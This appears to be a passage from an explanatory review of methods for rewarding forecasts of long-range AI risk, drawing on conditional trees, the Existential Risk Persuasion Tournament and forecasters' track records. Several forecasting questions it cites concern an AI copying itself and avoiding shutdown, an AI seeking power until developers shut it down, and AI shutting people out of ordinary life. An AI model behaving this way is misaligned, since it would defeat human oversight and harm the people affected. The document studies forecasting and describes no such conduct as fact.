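The scheme relies on deep facts, such as the physical limits of computing, that influence both *S* and *L* as well as what forecasters know. People who have learned the same facts should agree about both questions. Chance events, such as office politics at a leading AI company, may also affect the outcomes, but the scheme requires that forecasters know less about these than about the deep facts.

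This assumption looks doubtful for the most disputed AI questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. If an expert and a superforecaster give the same forecast for *S*, the scheme could penalize the expert for honestly reporting what they think *S* implies. Tereick presented the scheme as one of several ideas for others to develop.

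### Searching for informative questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for questions whose answers would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise their estimate of the risk. They chose the best one, assumed it had happened, and repeated the exercise for a later date. This produced a conditional tree, a branching sequence of events with a new estimate of the risk at each step. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

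They then asked forecasters for the probability of extinction, *U*, the probability of each nearer event, *c*, and the probability of *U* given *c*. The probability of *U* without *c* follows from these three. The value of information is

VOI = P(*c*) × *D*(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*))

where

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

*D* measures how far a forecaster's belief moves from *b* to *a*. Because the formula weights each move by its probability, a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen usually adds little. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the value of learning the answer to *U* itself, which gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about *U* that answering the nearer question is expected to remove. The invented milestone *S* would score 19%.

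None of the real questions resolving by 2030 came close to that. Superforecasters rated 13 of the generated questions and ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The generated questions resolving in 2030 removed 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, nine times as much as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but with so few forecasters this could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

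The comparison is biased toward the new method. Most of the 13 questions had already passed a quick screening for informativeness, so the ninefold figure doesn't apply to the average of all 75. The researchers had picked the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they care about its answer rather than because it helps predict something else.

There were also only eight superforecasters, and one of them strongly influenced the result. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or other parts of ordinary life. That forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Under the formula, that answer scores 25%. The average for all eight was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

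Eleven experts, nearly all of whom put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, rated random subsets of the questions. For some of the questions, the table shows the average share of uncertainty that each group expected the answer to remove.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
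| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No highly capable AI exists that meets tests of safe behaviour | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 removed an average of 5.9% of the uncertainty for experts, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030. The questions experts found most useful were therefore too distant for rewards to motivate much work. Superforecasters saw little difference in usefulness between the two groups of questions.

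These figures are people's own predictions of how far they would change their minds. Some forecasters found this hard to judge, and their first answers often implied that extinction together with the nearer event was more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking forecasters again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they have changed their minds as much as they predicted.

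On shorter questions, researchers can already measure changes of opinion. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote a nearer question that should resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the nearer question resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after. They could observe the price change only for the answer that occurred, but the average change across many questions estimates the value of information, provided that prices are accurate on average and nothing else moves them at the same time.

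Only three of the eight models did significantly better than picking a random moment in the window. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for random timing and 0.129 for picking the largest price change with hindsight. Stronger models released since then may do better. McCaslin and colleagues found their own method very laborious, and AI could make the search much easier.

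Small differences in wording had large effects on scores. One Polymarket question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, which resolved as the market reacted to two arrests and scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question also required charges, which came four days later, after the market had reacted, and it scored 0.002 bits.

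### What the answers in 2030 could settle

A question may be informative to two people who disagree without narrowing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would narrow it. In April and May 2023 they worked with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the typical sceptic spent 80. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

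One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and a no would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair of opponents, their own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of 5%.

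The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, argues that no single question is likely to narrow such a strong disagreement much. If both sides agreed that catastrophe had a 25% chance if some near event happened and no chance otherwise, someone who put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20% would have to give the near event an 80% chance, and someone who put it at 0.12% would have to give the event about 0.5%. Few near-term AI questions divide people so sharply. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

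So most of the disagreement is about what near events would imply for distant ones, and scoring forecasts of the near events doesn't reward anyone for getting those implications right. The participants made these forecasts in 2023, and people who have seen the progress since then might find better questions.

### Combining questions into an index

One proxy provides little information, so a sponsor can combine several into an index, a single number that tracks a broad change. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a set of early warning signs for a scenario in which AI displaces many white-collar workers by about 2040. Experts chose the signs in 2015, looking for ones closely related to the scenario but not to each other, since two signs that always appear together are barely more informative than one.

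To turn such a set into an index, the sponsor decides whether a yes to each question points towards the scenario or away from it, and how much weight it deserves. In one simple scheme, a forecast of 50% contributes nothing, and the index runs from −100 to +100. Each contribution is 200 × weight × (forecast − 0.5), with the sign reversed if a yes points away from the scenario. Three invented questions for 2030 illustrate this:

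| Question | Forecast | A yes points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI handle most calls to large banks? | 60% | Towards | 0.5 | +10 |
| Will law firms employ 10% fewer people? | 30% | Towards | 0.3 | −12 |
| Will the law require human approval of most loans? | 40% | Away | 0.2 | +4 |

The index stands at +2. If the forecast for bank calls rises to 80%, the index rises to +22. But if the sponsor had given the law firms a weight of 0.6 and the other two questions 0.2 each, the original forecasts would put the index at −16. A platform can score the three forecasts in 2030, but the outcomes won't show which weights were right.

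McCaslin and colleagues avoided weights by asking seven superforecasters for the chance of extinction under every combination of answers to four questions. The group's estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its level at the time if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. This method allows for overlap between the questions, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 with four questions to 1,024 with ten. The estimates were also unstable. Between the main survey and this one, two of the seven roughly quadrupled their estimates, which raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%.

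### When the condition is a policy

A warning sign doesn't have to cause the event it predicts. But governments considering an AI policy want to know what the policy would cause, and conditional forecasts can badly mislead them about that.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be one in which AI is dangerous or one in which it is fairly safe. Without a licensing law for advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe is 30% in the dangerous world and 3% in the safe one. The law would cut these to 20% and 2%. Alarming incidents make legislators more willing to act, so the law has an 80% chance of passing in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safe one. An honest and perfectly informed forecaster who doesn't know which world this is would then report:

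- P(catastrophe | law) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%
- P(catastrophe | no law) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

The law reduces the risk by a third in both worlds, but the forecasts make the law appear to double it. The scoring rule is working correctly when it rewards exactly these answers.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would instead ask how the risk would change if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The policy's adoption would then no longer be evidence of how dangerous AI is. But like most of the COVID-19 policy questions, this one can never resolve, so they would pay forecasters by reciprocal scoring.

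### Rigour against relevance

In these cases, the questions that a platform can settle most cleanly tend to be less useful. One popular platform question that McCaslin and colleagues tested, about language models playing chess, removed 0.00% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The question about extinction-level pathogens removed much more, but it resolves on the opinions of a panel. At least 60% of the panel must think such a pathogen will probably be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% must think it could be made for under $5 million. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

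Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock respond to this trade-off with a portfolio that mixes questions that resolve clearly but may not matter much with questions that plainly matter but are hard to resolve. They would also pair every question that takes years to resolve with a reciprocal scoring question, which asks people to predict others' forecasts of the same event. They hypothesize that these predictions lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons than forecasts of events, because quick feedback makes people more careful. They acknowledge that nobody knows how fast the connection between near indicators and distant risks weakens. A sponsor could begin to measure this by checking how well this year's indicators predict events two or five years later, but would still have to guess how much further the pattern extends.

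## Trusting forecasters by their near-term record

A sponsor can also leave the distant forecasts unrewarded. Forecasters compete on questions that resolve within a year or two, and the sponsor scores them with an ordinary scoring rule. The sponsor then gives the more accurate forecasters more weight when combining everyone's forecasts for 2060 or 2100. This method doesn't require a proxy for the distant question or a second group whose forecasts the first group tries to match.

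Trusting forecasters by their near-term record requires that short-range skill carries over to questions decades away, and that people with good records work hard on a question that earns them nothing. Their pay is the same whatever they report about 2100, so they have no financial reason to lie, but no financial reason to be careful either. Somebody with an agenda could build a good record honestly and then use the extra weight it gives them to push a distorted forecast.

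### Turning a record into a weight

Giving more weight to forecasters with better records works on questions that resolve soon. Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project in a US intelligence forecasting tournament. The project moved the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, and they became the first superforecasters. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's algorithm for combining forecasts beat an unweighted average by 35%. Weighting by record accounts for only part of that gain, because the algorithm also favoured recent forecasts and moved the average closer to 0% or 100%.

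Metaculus's standard community forecast gives more weight to recent forecasts and doesn't account for forecasters' records, but for years the platform also published a "Metaculus Prediction" that weighted users by past accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares past accuracy with psychological tests as ways of identifying good forecasters. The tests help while records are short, but past accuracy becomes the better guide as more questions resolve.

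The weights given to forecasters can matter a lot on a distant question. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and another puts it at 20%. With equal weights, their average is 11%. If the first forecaster has a better record and gets three times the weight, the average falls to 6.5%. Nobody will know for decades whether that was an improvement.

Selecting only the top scorer can also distort the record. Suppose eleven people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the sponsor will hire whoever scores best. If they all report 70%, each has one chance in eleven of getting the job. Someone who reports 71% while the others report 70% will get the job if the event happens, and so expects a 70% chance of being hired. Witkowski et al. (2021) remove this temptation by holding a lottery for each event, with better odds for better scores, and selecting whoever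 wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. But the method guarantees honest forecasts only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another. AI questions often violate this condition, because a single advance can raise AI systems' scores on many tests at once.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the main test of whether near-term records can help with distant questions. It followed a proposal by Karger and colleagues for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while also asking about threats to humanity's survival. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these two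 numbers, but also counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round. The paper treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong.

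The organisers rewarded accuracy on the short-run questions by comparing forecasts with outcomes. For years after 2030, they used a form of reciprocal scoring in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Only the prediction of others' answers determined the reciprocal score, so people could report an unpopular belief about 2100 without losing money, but they earned nothing directly for getting that belief right. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written explanations.

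Many participants found it hard to keep working. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts had dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and "losing more and more intrinsic motivation". Another kept going because they felt committed, believed in the value of forecasting and wanted the money. The dropouts make the groups harder to compare, since the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas about the future.

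The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table also shows forecasts from the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
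| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite the prizes for persuasion. The experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so the forecast a sponsor ends up with depends largely on which group it trusts.

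Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk. This is a reason to favour the lower estimates if skill at predicting others is a sign of accuracy. Hadshar reports some evidence that this skill is associated with short-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether it is associated with accuracy over decades. The superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and that advantage may have nothing to do with accuracy, because they form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. Five experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

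### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

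| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so the outcomes aren't independent. If they were, they would together favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. Counted as one outcome, they favour it by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, which is a separate question from whether a very capable AI would kill everyone.

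The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A sponsor who weights people by a single overall score would miss both differences. Scoring people only on the AI questions would fix that but leave a much shorter record.

Combining forecasts mattered more for accuracy than choosing between forecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely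 events or quantities that change slowly.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement about 2100. The most accurate participants may still be better at judging 2100, but nobody can tell yet.

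A record of 38 questions is also noisy. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as 0.1. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute could easily have missed a weak relationship.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once these questions resolve, the institute can compare people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight.

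### Accuracy over ten years and more

Checking old forecasts is quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve, but Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that later became Coefficient Giving, learned little from the ones it found that looked at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964, for instance, expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline for comparison. Many organisers also had no plan to check the answers, so forecasters had only weak incentives to be accurate. Their failures therefore reveal little about how well people would do if they had a reason to be careful.

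Tetlock's earlier research on expert political judgement came closer to a fair test. He asked experts for probabilities of events up to 25 years away, but when he published the results in 2005, few forecasts of more than five years had resolved. Accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out, though Open Philanthropy's reviewer found the decline smaller than expected. The Good Judgment Project can't supply the missing long-range evidence, because it identified superforecasters mostly from forecasts of events one to six months away, and a question about 2100 takes hundreds of times longer to resolve.

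At least one study has scored forecasts against outcomes 25 years later. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites this 2023 paper, in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics and achieved a Brier score of 0.07. Someone who knew only that 7.5% of such events happen, and gave each a 7.5% chance, would get about the same score, so good scores on things that rarely change are weak evidence that forecasters will be accurate about AI.

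Comparing accuracy across horizons has a similar problem. Users of PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their forecasts, had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.162 on questions less than a year away and 0.140 on those more than five years away, but the distant questions were probably easier. Frequent users did better than occasional ones, apparently at every horizon, which mildly supports the idea that skill carries over. But frequent use isn't the same as a good record, and users could judge the outcomes of their own questions.

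### Good records and bad AI forecasts

Forecasting skill also has to carry over from one subject to another, and people with good general records have found AI unusually hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

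Experts made large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

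If a sponsor had used these results to weight forecasters, company leaders would have gained influence over forecasts for 2100. Those leaders have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, and during a period of rapid progress such predictions look accurate whether they come from skill or salesmanship. The sponsor would need a record that included a slowdown to tell the two apart.

Some forecasts of AI progress were nearly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked for predictions of the coming year's AI test results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points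 too low.

AI forecasters could solve the problem of effort, since they don't need a reward to work on a question about 2100. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts don't think this reveals a flaw, because one unexpected acceleration can make a good forecaster wrong on dozens of related questions in the same year. But bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation when the errors go the same way year after year.

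Even a forecaster with a good record on AI may have earned it on the wrong part of the subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, AI agents and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, neither of which arrived as he predicted. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that extending trend lines does little to predict them. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 depends partly on what governments do, so a record of predicting AI test scores shows only some of the skill needed to forecast it.

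### Whose record to trust

Sempere suspects that forecasters learn the wrong habits from short-term questions. People improve by making a forecast, checking it and correcting their methods, and nobody can repeat that cycle many times with 20-year questions. The rule of expecting slow change works well over a few months but may not over a few decades. Forecasters may not notice they have picked up such a rule or know where it came from.

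A record can also favour forecasters who ignore rare disasters. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe. If that is the chance each year, a forecaster who always answers 0% will score slightly better in every year without a catastrophe than one who correctly answers 2%. The chance of ten such years in a row is 82%, and a sponsor who relied on the record would then give more weight to the forecaster who answered 0%.

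Ordinary questions also don't test whether somebody can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but the survey had tested only the public.

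A sponsor who trusts forecasters with good records also has to choose which ones, because groups with good records disagree. Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, expects more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. Another reader of the announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in a yearly public contest also gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny.

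In 2026 this became part of a debate about whether charities should keep funding forecasting research. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's capabilities, and that it would be much more useful to identify people worth trusting. The institute is now trying to find the best AI forecasters through LEAP, its regular survey of experts. The chief executive argued that companies and governments already act on beliefs about AI's future, so somebody should record and check those beliefs, and that many of the answers will come in the next few years. For longer-term questions, the institute pays experts and forecasters directly instead of relying on prediction markets.

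The chief executive also pointed to decisions that the research had influenced. Participants in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on those results. These findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better tests. A critic replied that influencing a decision doesn't show that the research improved it. The chief executive agreed, but said that confidentiality prevented the institute from publishing much of its evidence.
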